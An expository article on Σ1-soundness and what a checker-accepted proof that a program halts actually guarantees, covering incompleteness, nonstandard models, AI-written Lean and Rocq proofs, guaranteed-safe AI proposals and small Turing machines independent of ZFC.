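# Σ1-Soundness and Machine-Checked Halting Proofs by AI: What a Proved Halting or Safety Claim Guarantees

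## What is a machine-checked proof that a program halts?

A machine-checked proof that a program halts is a formal proof ending with the statement that a certain program, on a certain input, stops after finitely many steps. A computer has checked every step of the proof. Engineers want such proofs because watching a program run settles the matter only if it stops. A program still running after an hour may stop in the next second, or never. For decades people slowly wrote these proofs by hand. In 2026, AI systems called AI provers also write them, and a proof checker accepts or rejects each proof.

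### Programs and halting claims

Here, a program is anything that works in definite steps. The state of the machine running it consists of the contents of its memory and its place in the program. At each step, the program's rules determine the next state. Some states are stopping states, and the program halts on an input if it reaches one of them from that input in a finite number of steps.

For example, one small program starts with a whole number above zero. Until the number is 1, the program repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 6, the number goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 to 1, and the program halts after eight steps. Starting from 27, the number climbs as high as 9,232 and reaches 1 after 111 steps.

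Logicians give every program a number, e, and write "program e halts on input n" as

∃s H(e, n, s)

which reads: there is a step count s after which e, started on n, has stopped. This is a halting claim. The inner part, H(e, n, s), is mechanically checkable. Given the three numbers, a patient clerk could run e for s steps and look. All the difficulty sits in the words "there is". If a suitable s exists, running the program will find it in the end; if none exists, the clerk waits forever and never learns so. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can answer the halting question correctly for every program and every input. That leaves plenty of room for proofs about particular programs.

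Sentences about programs come in several shapes, and the shape matters a great deal for what a proof of the sentence is worth.

A Σ1 sentence is a statement that some natural number has a mechanically checkable property. Halting claims have this form because a program halts if it stops after some number of steps. For example, "the halving-and-tripling program halts on 27" is true because the program reaches 1 after 111 steps.

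A Π1 sentence states that every natural number has some mechanically checkable property. Safety claims often have this form, stating that after any number of steps, the program is not in a bad state. For example, suppose a program tries every combination of positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n above 2, and stops if it finds aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The claim that this program never halts is a Π1 sentence equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. Stérin (2026), in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)*, points out that for any Π1 sentence one can build a machine that searches for a counterexample, and the sentence is true exactly when the machine runs forever. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is also a Π1 sentence.

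A Π2 sentence is a statement that for every number n there is a number m such that n and m have some checkable property. "The program halts on every input" has this form because it means that for every input there is a number of steps after which the program has stopped. For example, Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers replaces the pair (a, b) with b and the remainder of a divided by b, and repeats this until the second number is 0. The second number shrinks in every round and cannot drop below 0, so the program halts on every pair.

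A proof for 27 can write out all 111 steps, but the proof for Euclid's method covers infinitely many inputs without running the program on any of them. Most interesting termination proofs are like the one for Euclid's method. They establish that a stopping step exists without exhibiting it, so the reader has no finished run to look at and has to rely on the reasoning and the axioms it starts from.

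### Theories, formal proofs and truth

A theory is a set of axioms and rules of inference whose proofs a computer can check. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication. It also has induction: if a property holds of 0, and whenever it holds of a number it also holds of the next, then it holds of every number. (The argument about Euclid's method uses induction implicitly.) A formal proof in a theory is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Checking the list takes no insight, but these lists get so long that software generally does the checking, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

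The software is called a proof assistant. Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the most popular one among mathematicians. Most of Lean, such as its editor, automation and error messages, is there for convenience. Proofs are checked by the kernel, a small program inside the proof assistant on which everything else relies. De Moura told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that a user needs to trust only the kernel to trust a result proved in Lean. Users can also export a Lean proof as data and run other checkers on it. Two of those checkers are verified, and de Moura expects a third soon.

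A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory is worthless as evidence because, in ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every sentence, including that every program halts and that no program does.

Consistency concerns only which strings of symbols one can derive from which others, whereas the truth of a halting claim depends on the standard natural numbers. These are 0, 1, 2 and so on, each reached from 0 by adding 1 finitely many times. A halting claim is true if the program has stopped after some standard number of steps. The word "standard" is necessary because the axioms of arithmetic also fit larger structures, which contain all the ordinary numbers and further elements greater than every one of them, and no real computer can run for a number of steps given by one of those further elements.

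### Accepted, provable, true

It's easy to hear "the proof checked" and conclude "the program halts". There are two jumps in that conclusion.

A kernel accepting a proof is an event in which a particular piece of software reads a file and reports no error. It is normally excellent evidence for a mathematical fact, namely that the theory proves the statement. This means that a correct list of steps from the axioms to the statement exists, whether or not anyone has written it down. But software has bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 and made Lean show its blue check marks beside a bogus proof of Fermat's theorem. The theorem is true and Lean's theory does prove it, but the file Lean accepted was not a proof of it.

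The other step, from provable to true, can fail even when the checker has no bugs. Suppose we add to Peano arithmetic an axiom stating that a certain program halts, when in fact it runs forever. The enlarged theory proves in one line that the program halts, and a flawless kernel for that theory accepts the proof. For suitably chosen programs, the false axiom never leads to a contradiction. Σ1-soundness rules out such cases. A theory is Σ1-sound if every Σ1 sentence it proves is true of the standard natural numbers.

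Nobody would add such an axiom to a working proof assistant on purpose, but the example shows that a checker cannot test whether its axioms are true of the natural numbers. It checks only whether a proof follows from the axioms and rules it was built for.

### Proofs that nobody reads

This matters mostly because people increasingly can't read the proofs and judge the arguments for themselves. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and ran to some 500,000 lines, by Hales' account. In March 2026 the company Math Inc. announced an AI-written proof of the sphere-packing theorem in 24 dimensions, which was also about 500,000 lines long before pruning cut it to 200,000. In May a group at Meta had AI formalize a large part of 26 mathematics textbooks.

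Between August 7 and 17, 2026, a team of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas, in roughly 13 million lines (10.5 million without generated boilerplate). Humans occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* calls it the largest Lean proof ever constructed, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the community library of over 700 contributors on which it builds.

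Reading the proof at one line per second, day and night, would take about five months, so people checked it with software instead. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a multi-year project to formalize the same theorem, Fermat's Last Theorem, compiled the code on a 96-core machine. He reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that this took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib. He then ran comparator, a separate checking tool, and the proof passed. Anthropic also used comparator, along with another external checker, nanoda. The proof depends on no axioms except Lean's three standard ones, and comparator confirmed that the theorem it proves matches Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem.

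Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the human proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was fine, and he says that the formalization tells mathematicians essentially nothing new about the theorem. But if an AI prover writes both a new program and the proof that it halts, the kernel's acceptance of the proof may be the only evidence anybody has that the program halts.

AI provers have written proofs about programs. In February 2026 Stérin and Yannick Forster gave Claude Opus 4.6 the 260 lemmas of an existing proof about BB(4), the longest run of any halting Turing machine with four states (a Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer). The proof was in Rocq, another proof assistant, and the model proved 258 of the lemmas. The published solution was most likely in the model's training data, as Stérin concedes, which weakens this evidence. In a separate trial the model proved in Lean that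 a certain program in Fractran, a language whose programs are lists of fractions, never halts. No human had analyzed that program, and the model came up with its own intermediate lemmas.

Outside mathematics, engineers have used proof assistants to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems, as Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes. Knight (2026), in *Why math proofs are becoming essential as AI attacks speed up*, reports that Amazon Web Services has applied related methods from automated reasoning, a branch of mathematical logic, to its own systems for a decade. Its new service Greenlight uses them to put firm limits on what customers' AI agents do. Amazon's security chief, Steve Schmidt, wants such tools to prove that a piece of data is or is not accessible. The claim that no sequence of steps leads to the data is about every possible run, much like the Π1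 sentences above.

### Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want to use proofs as the basis for controlling AI itself. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that the only path to controllable advanced AI is to build systems that provably meet requirements set by humans. The idea is attractive because checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so a powerful, untrusted AI can do the searching while people need to trust only the small checker. *Towards guaranteed safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a general framework with three parts: a world model, which describes the AI system's surroundings mathematically; a safety specification, which formally states what the system must and must not do; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification within the model.

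A passage quoted in the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* mentions DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware with a remote-operated kill-switch. The guarantee for the synthesizer would be a Π1 claim that the machine does not produce the pathogen at any step. The guarantee for the kill-switch would be closer to a halting claim, since it requires that whenever the operator sends the signal, the hardware has stopped at some later step.

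Critics of formal verification often cite Turing's result. One reply in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems so that proofs about them are possible. This seems right, and some compilers and operating systems have already been verified, but the essay's own objection is harder to answer. It argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, so a proof about what an AI system does to the world is really a proof about a model of the world. Even for ordinary software, it is hard to establish that a theorem describes what actually runs.

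The largest public attempt to carry out the program, Safeguarded AI, has narrowed its aims. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs it with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, and ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists Tegmark and Omohundro's paper among its sources. The original plan of early 2024 was to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical settings, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In November 2025 Dalrymple, then the director of Safeguarded AI, announced a change of course in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), because general AI models had improved faster than expected and specialized ones no longer seemed worth the investment. By May 2026 Safeguarded AI had cancelled its machine-learning branch and moved the £18 million meant for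 it into verification tools. The new director, Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The first target is now cybersecurity, where verified components withstood sustained attack by testers in an earlier American defense program, including on a manned helicopter.

The ambitious version of guaranteed-safe AI is further off than its proponents hoped, but the method it depends on, in which AI provers send proofs to small checkers, is used more every month. Ammann's plan includes a shared store of formal results in which every theorem is "guaranteed true (modulo the proof checker and its axioms)". The importance of that qualification is easiest to see with one program and one input. Suppose an AI prover submits a proof, millions of lines long, that the program halts on that input. Nobody reads the proof, but the checker accepts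 it. The question is whether the program actually halts.

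## Why does a proved halting claim hold exactly when the theory is Σ1-sound?

A program proved to halt does halt if the theory behind the checker is Σ1-sound and the checker has made no mistake. If the theory is not Σ1-sound, some of the halting claims it proves are false. It still proves many true ones, but even a flawless proof in it doesn't guarantee that the program halts. "Exactly when" therefore applies to all the halting claims the theory proves, taken together, rather than to each one separately.

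### The equivalence

In arithmetic, a property is mechanically checkable if a formula can express it using only addition, multiplication, equality, order, the connectives "and", "or" and "not", and quantifiers with an explicit limit, such as "for every x up to n". A computer can decide any such formula for particular numbers by checking finitely many cases. A Σ1 sentence has the form ∃y F(y), where F is checkable and y has no limit. For convenience, we let s in the halting claim ∃s H(e, n, s) encode the full state-by-state record of the run, not only the number of steps. Checking H then means reading the record from its first line to its last.

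Isaacson (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, uses the standard definition of Σ1-soundness, that every Σ1 sentence the theory proves is true. (For a theory about sets or types, the condition applies to the sentences that translate arithmetic into its language.) The result to prove is this, for any theory T with a modest stock of arithmetic:

T is Σ1-sound if and only if every program that T proves to halt on an input really does halt on it.

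The left-to-right direction is immediate. A halting claim is a Σ1 sentence, so if every Σ1 sentence that T proves is true, so is every halting claim that T proves.

From right to left, suppose that T proves no false halting claims, and let ∃y F(y) be any Σ1 sentence that T proves, whether or not it mentions programs. Write a program that checks F(0), then F(1), then F(2), and stops at the first success. Each check takes finite time, so this search halts if and only if ∃y F(y) is true. The rest goes in five steps:

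1. T proves ∃y F(y).
2. T proves "if ∃y F(y), then the search halts".
3. So T proves that the search halts.
4. T proves no false halting claims, so the search does halt.
5. The search can only halt at a number k for which F(k) holds, so ∃y F(y) is true.

The sentence "some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes" denies Goldbach's conjecture. Its search program tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halts if it finds such a number. If the conjecture is true but T proves this sentence, then T also proves that the search halts, although it runs forever. In the same way, if T proves any false Σ1 sentence, it also proves a false halting claim.

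Only step 2 requires arithmetic, because T has to prove that the search will get as far as y. The proof is by induction. Given a record of the search through the first y numbers, one can add another check, unless the search has already stopped. A record of y checks has at least y entries, so the number encoding it is at least roughly 2^y, and T must be able to prove that numbers of that size exist. Elementary arithmetic is enough. *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability* (2019) describes this theory as having the usual axioms for zero, successor, addition, multiplication and powers of 2, with induction only for checkable formulas. This is much less induction than Peano arithmetic has.

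One can use a somewhat weaker theory by phrasing Σ1 sentences differently. Solovay (2007), in *Sigma-1 Completeness*, considered the related task of proving inside a weak theory that every true Σ1 sentence has a proof. He wrote each Σ1 sentence as a claim that some y makes a given Turing machine halt within a short time limit. He concluded that Buss's system S¹₂ can prove the result for sentences in this form, though it cannot prove that 2^n exists for every n. He found it hard to see how a weaker system could. These limits don't affect users of proof assistants, whose theories contain far more arithmetic.

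### A finished run is already a proof

A Σ1-sound theory proves no false halting claims. It also proves every true halting claim, and this direction doesn't require soundness. Logicians call a theory Σ1-complete if it proves every true Σ1 sentence, and even very weak theories have this property.

Isaacson's notes prove it for a theory called R, due to Raphael Robinson. R has no induction and cannot even prove that x + y = y + x for all x and y. Its infinitely many axioms are every correct addition and multiplication of particular numbers, the fact that different numerals name different numbers, and, for each n, the facts that any number up to n is one of 0, 1, …, n and that every number is either at most n or at least n.

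When the halving-and-tripling program starts on 27, its run begins 27, 82, 41. The axioms of R include 3 · 27 = 81 and 81 + 1 = 82, which justify the first step, and 41 + 41 = 82, which justifies the second. Justifying all 111 steps this way gives a proof in R that the record is a halting run. One rule of logic then yields a proof that there is a halting run.

The general proof works the same way. R can calculate the value of any expression built from particular numbers. A statement about "every x up to n" splits into n + 1 cases, because for each n, R has an axiom listing the numbers up to n. So R proves every true checkable sentence. If ∃y F(y) is true, then F(k) is true for some number k, so R proves F(k) and therefore ∃y F(y). Every theory that contains R can do the same.

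Soundness is therefore the only direction in doubt, and a Σ1-sound theory proves exactly the true halting claims. This is a special case of a theorem that *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) states for R0, a close relative of R, and every Σ1-sound theory extending it. R0, Peano arithmetic and even very strong Σ1-sound set theories therefore prove the same claims of the form "program e halts on input n". A stronger theory can still prove these claims in far fewer lines, and it can prove that more programs halt on *every* input. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) explains that, because provability matches halting, any procedure for deciding what is provable would also decide the halting problem, so no such procedure exists.

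Consistency alone doesn't rule out false halting theorems, although it does rule out false checkable ones if the theory contains R. If such a theory proved a false checkable sentence X, then "not X" would be true and checkable, so R would prove it and the theory would contradict itself. Isaacson points out that this argument fails for halting claims. The negation of "e halts on n" is "e never halts on n", a Π1 sentence that no finite run establishes. The theory may have no proof of that negation, in which case proving the false halting claim causes no contradiction.

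Boolos (1985) proves in *1-Consistency and the Diamond* that a theory is Σ1-sound exactly when it is consistent with every true Π1 sentence. If a theory T proves that program e halts when it doesn't, then the true Π1 sentence "e never halts" contradicts T. Conversely, if some true Π1 sentence contradicts T, then T proves its negation, which is a false Σ1 sentence. So if a theory is consistent but not Σ1-sound, there is some program that runs forever for which adding the axiom "this program never halts" would make the theory inconsistent.

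Running programs will never expose such a theory, because a program that it falsely proves to halt just keeps running. An inconsistent theory, by contrast, can be exposed by searching through its proofs until a contradiction turns up. Boolos makes the difference precise by classifying consistency as a Π1 condition and Σ1-soundness as a Π2 condition. Σ1-soundness amounts to the claim that a certain program halts on every input. That program takes a proof in T of a halting claim, identifies the program the claim is about, and runs it.

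### From one input to every input

Most useful termination theorems cover all inputs. The sentence "e halts on every input" is Π2, one level above a halting claim, but trusting it requires no stronger assumption than Σ1-soundness.

Suppose T is Σ1-sound and proves ∀n ∃s H(e, n, s). Then T also proves each instance of this claim, such as ∃s H(e, 27, s). That instance is a Σ1 sentence, so it is true, and e halts on 27. The same reasoning works for every other standard number, so e halts on every input.

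For Euclid's method, the general theorem implies that the method halts on the pair (252, 198). Running the method confirms this, producing the pairs (198, 54), (54, 36), (36, 18) and (18, 0). The argument uses one instance at a time, so T never has to prove infinitely many claims at once. The person who relies on T makes the step to "every input" by reasoning outside T.

The converse is trivial, because putting an idle "for every n" in front of a Σ1 sentence makes it a Π2 sentence. Σ1-soundness and Π2-soundness are therefore the same condition. Logicians express this formally with reflection principles, which state that whatever a theory proves in a given class of sentences is true. According to *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018), elementary arithmetic proves that reflection for Σ1 sentences and reflection for Π2 sentences are equivalent. *Local reflection, definable elements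 and 1-provability* gives the general form, with the same equivalence between each Σn and Πn+1. Elementary arithmetic is a weak theory, so the step from one input to all inputs is safe even for someone who accepts very little mathematics.

The method does not extend to Σ2 sentences such as "There is an input on which e never halts". A Σ2 sentence begins with "there is" and continues with "for every", so it has no instances to pick, and a Σ1-sound theory can prove a false sentence of this form.

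### Consistent, Σ1-sound, ω-consistent, sound

Four conditions come up in this subject, and for theories that contain R they form a chain:

sound for all arithmetic ⇒ ω-consistent ⇒ Σ1-sound ⇒ consistent

A theory is sound for all arithmetic if every arithmetical sentence it proves is true. It is ω-consistent if it never proves "some number has property P" while refuting P for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

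Soundness implies ω-consistency. If a sound theory proves "some number has P", then some number k does have P, so the theory cannot prove that k lacks P.

ω-consistency implies Σ1-soundness. Suppose T proves that e halts on n when in fact e runs forever. Then no number s encodes a halting run. For each particular s, this is a true checkable fact, so T proves each of these facts by Σ1-completeness. But T also proves that some s encodes a halting run, so T is not ω-consistent. This argument uses ω-consistency only for a checkable property. That restricted version is called 1-consistency, and Isaacson proves that it is equivalent to Σ1-soundness for theories like these.

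The last implication is immediate, since an inconsistent theory proves everything.

None of these implications holds in reverse. For example, a consistent theory can fail to be Σ1-sound. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the false Σ1 axiom that Peano arithmetic proves a contradiction.

A Σ1-sound theory can fail to be ω-consistent. A general theorem in *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories* (Salehi and Seraji, 2015) implies that some programs halt on every input although Peano arithmetic cannot prove it, even with every true Π1 sentence as an extra axiom. Let e be such a program, and let T be Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "e fails to halt on some input". T proves that e halts on 0, 1, 2 and so on, because each finished run is a proof, so T is not ω-consistent. But T is still consistent with all the true Π1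 sentences, which makes it Σ1-sound by Boolos' criterion. Whenever T proves that a program halts, whether on one input or on all inputs, the claim is true. This construction is a special case of one in *On Gödel's "Much Weaker" Assumption* (Salehi, 2022), which shows that no fixed level of soundness, however high, implies ω-consistency.

Georg Kreisel showed in 1955 that an ω-consistent theory can still be unsound. In Salehi's presentation, the proof starts with an ω-consistent theory T and constructs a sentence κ equivalent to "T with κ added is not ω-consistent". κ is a Σ3 sentence, and adding a true Σ3 sentence to an ω-consistent theory always leaves it ω-consistent. If κ were true, T with κ would therefore be ω-consistent, which contradicts κ. So κ is false, which means that T with κ is ω-consistent even though it has a false axiom. Halting claims are only Σ1 sentences, so they cannot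 express a falsehood this complex.

### What Gödel assumed

Logicians came to Σ1-soundness while weakening an assumption in Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Gödel constructed a sentence G equivalent to its own unprovability in a given theory. If the theory is consistent, it doesn't prove G. But to show that G is undecidable, Gödel also had to show that the theory doesn't prove "not G". That sentence is equivalent to the Σ1 sentence "there is a proof of G", which a consistent theory might prove even though it is false.

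In the opening sketch of his paper, Gödel assumed that everything provable is true. He then said he would replace this with "a purely formal and much weaker" assumption, ω-consistency. In *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, Scott Aaronson explains why Gödel couldn't just assume soundness. To prove his second theorem, that no such consistent theory proves its own consistency, Gödel needed to reason about the first theorem inside the theory. A theory cannot define truth for its own sentences, so a first theorem that assumed soundness could not even be stated there.

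ω-consistency was still more than he needed. Kreisel noted in 1957, by Isaacson's account, that 1-consistency suffices, and Gödel's own proof had never used the extra strength. Salehi adds that Gödel himself, on the last page of the paper, mentioned an even weaker sufficient condition: that the theory remain consistent when one adds the statement of its consistency. And in 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different undecidable sentence for which plain consistency is enough.

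Aaronson proves Rosser's version using programs that either accept or reject if they stop. The task is to guess which a given program M does, and either guess is allowed if M runs forever. No program can do this for every M. But a consistent theory that proved or disproved every statement would make it possible, because a program could search for a proof or disproof of "M accepts" and guess accordingly. If M stops, the theory can prove how it stopped from the finished run, and a consistent theory cannot also prove the opposite.

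Logicians were thus able to weaken the assumption for incompleteness from soundness to consistency, which Rosser did by changing the sentence. Someone who relies on halting proofs can't change the sentence, because they need to prove "this program halts". By the equivalence above, all such theorems are true only if the theory is Σ1-sound.

Σ1-soundness has since become a standard hypothesis. Saitou and Noguchi proved in Lean that the first incompleteness theorem holds for every Σ1-sound theory that extends R0 and whose axioms a computer can recognize. They first completed the proof in September 2024, without AI-generated code.

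### Incompleteness from the halting problem

Avigad (2005), in *Incompleteness via the halting problem*, derives incompleteness from facts about programs, and his derivations show exactly where a soundness assumption enters.

One of them concerns programs that halt on every input. We can number all the proofs in T. If proof number i establishes that some machine halts on every input, let kᵢ be the function that machine computes; otherwise let kᵢ always give 0. Define s(x) = kₓ(x) + 1. A program can compute s(x) by checking proof number x. If the proof establishes that a machine halts on every input, the program runs that machine on x and adds 1 to the result; otherwise it outputs 1. If T is Π2-sound, every such run ends, so the program for s halts on every input. But T cannot prove that it does. If proof number i established this, s would be the function kᵢ, and s(i) would equal s(i) + 1.

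The program for s runs machines that T proves halt on every input. Since T is Π2-sound, which is equivalent to being Σ1-sound, those machines do halt on every input, and so does s. If T proved this of a machine that doesn't halt on some input, s might not halt either. To show that T also doesn't *refute* the claim that s halts on every input, Avigad assumes that T is ω-consistent. Σ1-soundness would not be enough in general, because the theory with the false axiom about e is Σ1-sound but refutes a true claim of this kind.

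Avigad's other derivation starts from an attempt to solve the halting problem. Fritz (2018) describes a simpler attempt in an appendix to *Curious properties of free hypergraph C*-algebras*. It searches through all the proofs in T until it finds a proof that machine m halts or a proof that it doesn't, and answers accordingly. If T settled every such question correctly, this method would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So for some machine, T either proves neither answer or proves a wrong one. The method answers "yes" when it finds a halting proof, as an engineer does on reading one. Fritz points out that this assumes m halts if T proves that it does, and he stresses that T's consistency doesn't guarantee this.

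Avigad's version uses proofs of non-halting instead of proofs of halting. Given m and an input x, the procedure runs m on x and, in parallel, searches for a proof in T that m does *not* halt on x. It answers "yes" if the run halts and "no" if the search finds a proof.

Every "yes" is correct because the machine has actually stopped. Every "no" is correct if T is consistent, because if m did halt, T could prove this from its finished run, contradicting the proof that m doesn't halt. Since no program solves the halting problem, the consistency of T is enough to imply that the method never answers for some m and x. In those cases, m runs forever on x and T has no proof that it does.

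We can construct such a machine. Let m be the machine that, given x, searches for a proof in T that machine x does not halt on input x, and halts if it finds one. If T proved that m does not halt on its own number, m would find that proof when run on that number and halt. T would then also prove that m halts on its own number, and would be inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, m runs forever on its own number, and T cannot prove that it does.

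Avigad assumes that T is ω-consistent to rule out T proving the opposite, that m halts on m. Since m never halts on m, T can prove of each s that s is not a halting run, and an ω-consistent theory that proves this for every s cannot also prove that a halting run exists. Being a halting run is a checkable property, so this step requires only Σ1-soundness. If T is merely consistent, the argument does not rule out T proving that m halts on m.

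## Can a consistent theory prove that a program halts when it never does?

Yes. A simple example is a program that searches for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic and halts if it finds one. The program runs forever, but a consistent theory can prove that it halts. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931.

### A program that searches for contradictions

Let P be a program that goes through all finite strings of symbols, shortest first, and stops if it finds a correct proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that 0 = 1. Each check takes a finite time, so if PA has such a proof, P eventually finds it. So P halts if and only if PA is inconsistent.

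PA's axioms are true of the standard natural numbers and its rules preserve truth, so PA is consistent and P runs forever.

Adding the false axiom "P halts", or equivalently "PA is inconsistent", to PA gives a theory PA′ that proves in one line that P halts. PA′ is consistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic, and with axioms a computer can list, cannot prove its own consistency.

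*Versions of Gödel's incompleteness Theorem* (Maimon and Matos, 2014) presents the proof as a program called GÖDEL. The program copies its own code, a standard programming trick. Then, like the machine m in Avigad's derivation, it searches for a proof in PA that it never halts, and halts if it finds one. As with m, if PA is consistent, GÖDEL runs forever and PA cannot prove that it does.

The argument for the first half of that statement is elementary enough to formalize in PA, so PA proves "if PA is consistent, then GÖDEL never halts". If PA also proved its own consistency, it would prove that GÖDEL never halts, which a consistent PA cannot do. Formalizing the argument is most of the work in a full proof, because PA has to prove general facts about its own proofs, such as that every finished run yields a proof that the program halts.

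Suppose PA′, which is PA together with "PA is inconsistent", led to a contradiction. Then PA alone could prove, by contradiction, that PA is consistent, which the second theorem rules out. So PA′ is consistent, even though it proves that P halts and P never does.

PA′ also proves that PA′ is inconsistent. It contains all of PA's axioms, so it can prove that any contradiction in PA is also a contradiction in PA′. A consistent theory can therefore have "this theory is inconsistent" as a theorem.

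### Asking for the number of steps

P never halts, so it is still running after 1,000 steps, and PA′ can prove this by writing out those steps one by one. It can do the same for any other specific number of steps, although larger numbers need longer proofs. PA′ therefore refutes every specific step count, yet it also proves that P halts after some number of steps.

PA′ proves that there is a smallest number s such that P has halted by step s, because PA proves that if any number has a property, then a smallest number has it. PA′ also proves that s is greater than a trillion and that P is still running at step s − 1. But PA′ doesn't prove, for any particular number N, that P halts within N steps. That would be a false checkable sentence, and a consistent theory with this much arithmetic doesn't prove any of those.

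PA′ does not contradict itself here, because a formal proof is a finite list and can use only finitely many of the facts "P is still running after n steps". Any finite collection of these facts rules out halting only up to some number of steps, which is consistent with P halting later. To get a contradiction, PA′ would have to prove the single sentence "for every n, P is still running after n steps", and it has no rule for deriving that sentence from its infinitely many instances. Logicians study such a rule, the ω-rule, but a proof using it would have infinitely many premises, so no computer could check it.

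### A step count that no computer can reach

A model of a theory is a structure in which all of the theory's axioms are true. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent theory has a model, so PA′ has a model M. Since "P halts" is an axiom of PA′, M contains an element s for which "P has stopped after s steps" is true in M. This s cannot be a standard number (0, 1, 2, and so on), because PA′ proves that P is still running after each of those. So s is greater than every standard number, which makes M a nonstandard model.

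M starts with 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the element s lies beyond all of these. Counting down from s through s − 1, s − 2 and so on never reaches a standard number, because if s − 5, for example, were standard, then s would be too. So s belongs to a block of elements that continues without end in both directions, like the positive and negative whole numbers. Half of s, rounded down if necessary, is in a lower block and twice s is in a higher one, and there is no lowest block.

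Induction does not exclude these extra elements, because PA has induction only for properties that a formula of arithmetic can express, and being standard in M is not one of them. If some formula did express it, induction for that formula would be true in M. Since zero is standard, and x + 1 is standard whenever x is, every element of M would then be standard, and M would have no extra elements.

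*Every countable model of arithmetic or set theory has a pointwise-definable end extension* (2022) explains that it makes sense to talk about running a program inside M, even for a nonstandard number of steps. M contains an element that encodes a record of P's run. The record begins with P's starting state, each line follows from the one before by P's rules, and the last line is a stopping state. At every standard step, the record agrees with what a real computer running P would do. The last line is at a nonstandard step, so a real computer would never reach it.

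On that last line P has "found" a proof in PA that 0 = 1. This is an element of M that fits the arithmetical definition of such a proof, but it doesn't correspond to any finite list of sentences. Maimon and Matos note that if induction is restricted to formulas up to any fixed standard level of complexity, PA proves that the restricted theory is consistent. All of these theorems are true in M, so the supposed proof must use induction for a formula above every standard level, and that formula is infinitely long when seen from outside M.

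### The same construction for set theory

The same construction works beyond PA, for any consistent theory T that has enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. If P_T is the program that searches T for contradictions, then T plus the axiom "P_T halts" is consistent and proves a false halting claim. The construction also works for the type theory behind Lean.

The standard theory for most mathematicians is ZFC, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice. ZFC proves that P, the program that searches PA, never halts, because it can construct the natural numbers as a set and prove that PA's axioms are true of them. But if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that the program searching ZFC never halts. Some stronger theories can, such as ZFC plus the axiom that an inaccessible cardinal exists. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite set so large that the sets built up below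 it form a model of ZFC.

If ZFC is Σ1-sound, it proves neither that its own search program halts nor that it doesn't. If ZFC is consistent but not Σ1-sound, Gödel's theorem does not rule out that ZFC proves, without any extra axiom, the false claim that the program halts. Fritz considers the possibility that the natural numbers of a set theory include nonstandard ones, so that a machine halts only after a nonstandard number of steps, and cites an argument that this is a real possibility even for ZFC.

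### Small machines that set theory cannot decide

A program that searches for contradictions in ZFC sounds large, but it can be surprisingly small. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson constructed a Turing machine with 7,910 states that ZFC cannot prove to run forever, as they describe in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016). According to bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers*, explicit machines of this kind date only from that year, although logicians had long known how to prove that such machines exist. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* keeps a list of the records since then, and these are some of them:

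| States | Date | Found by | Known formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | none |
| 1,919 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | none |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | none |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel | none |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | none |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade | none |
| 335 | October 11, 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | none |
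| 254 | October 13, 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT | Rocq, by Ketchersid with Claude |
| 230 | October 19, 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT | Rocq, with GPT and Claude |
| 215 | October 21, 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Rocq, with Claude |

The record was still 215 states in early November 2026. These machines use two symbols, so the smallest has at most 430 rules, one for each combination of state and symbol.

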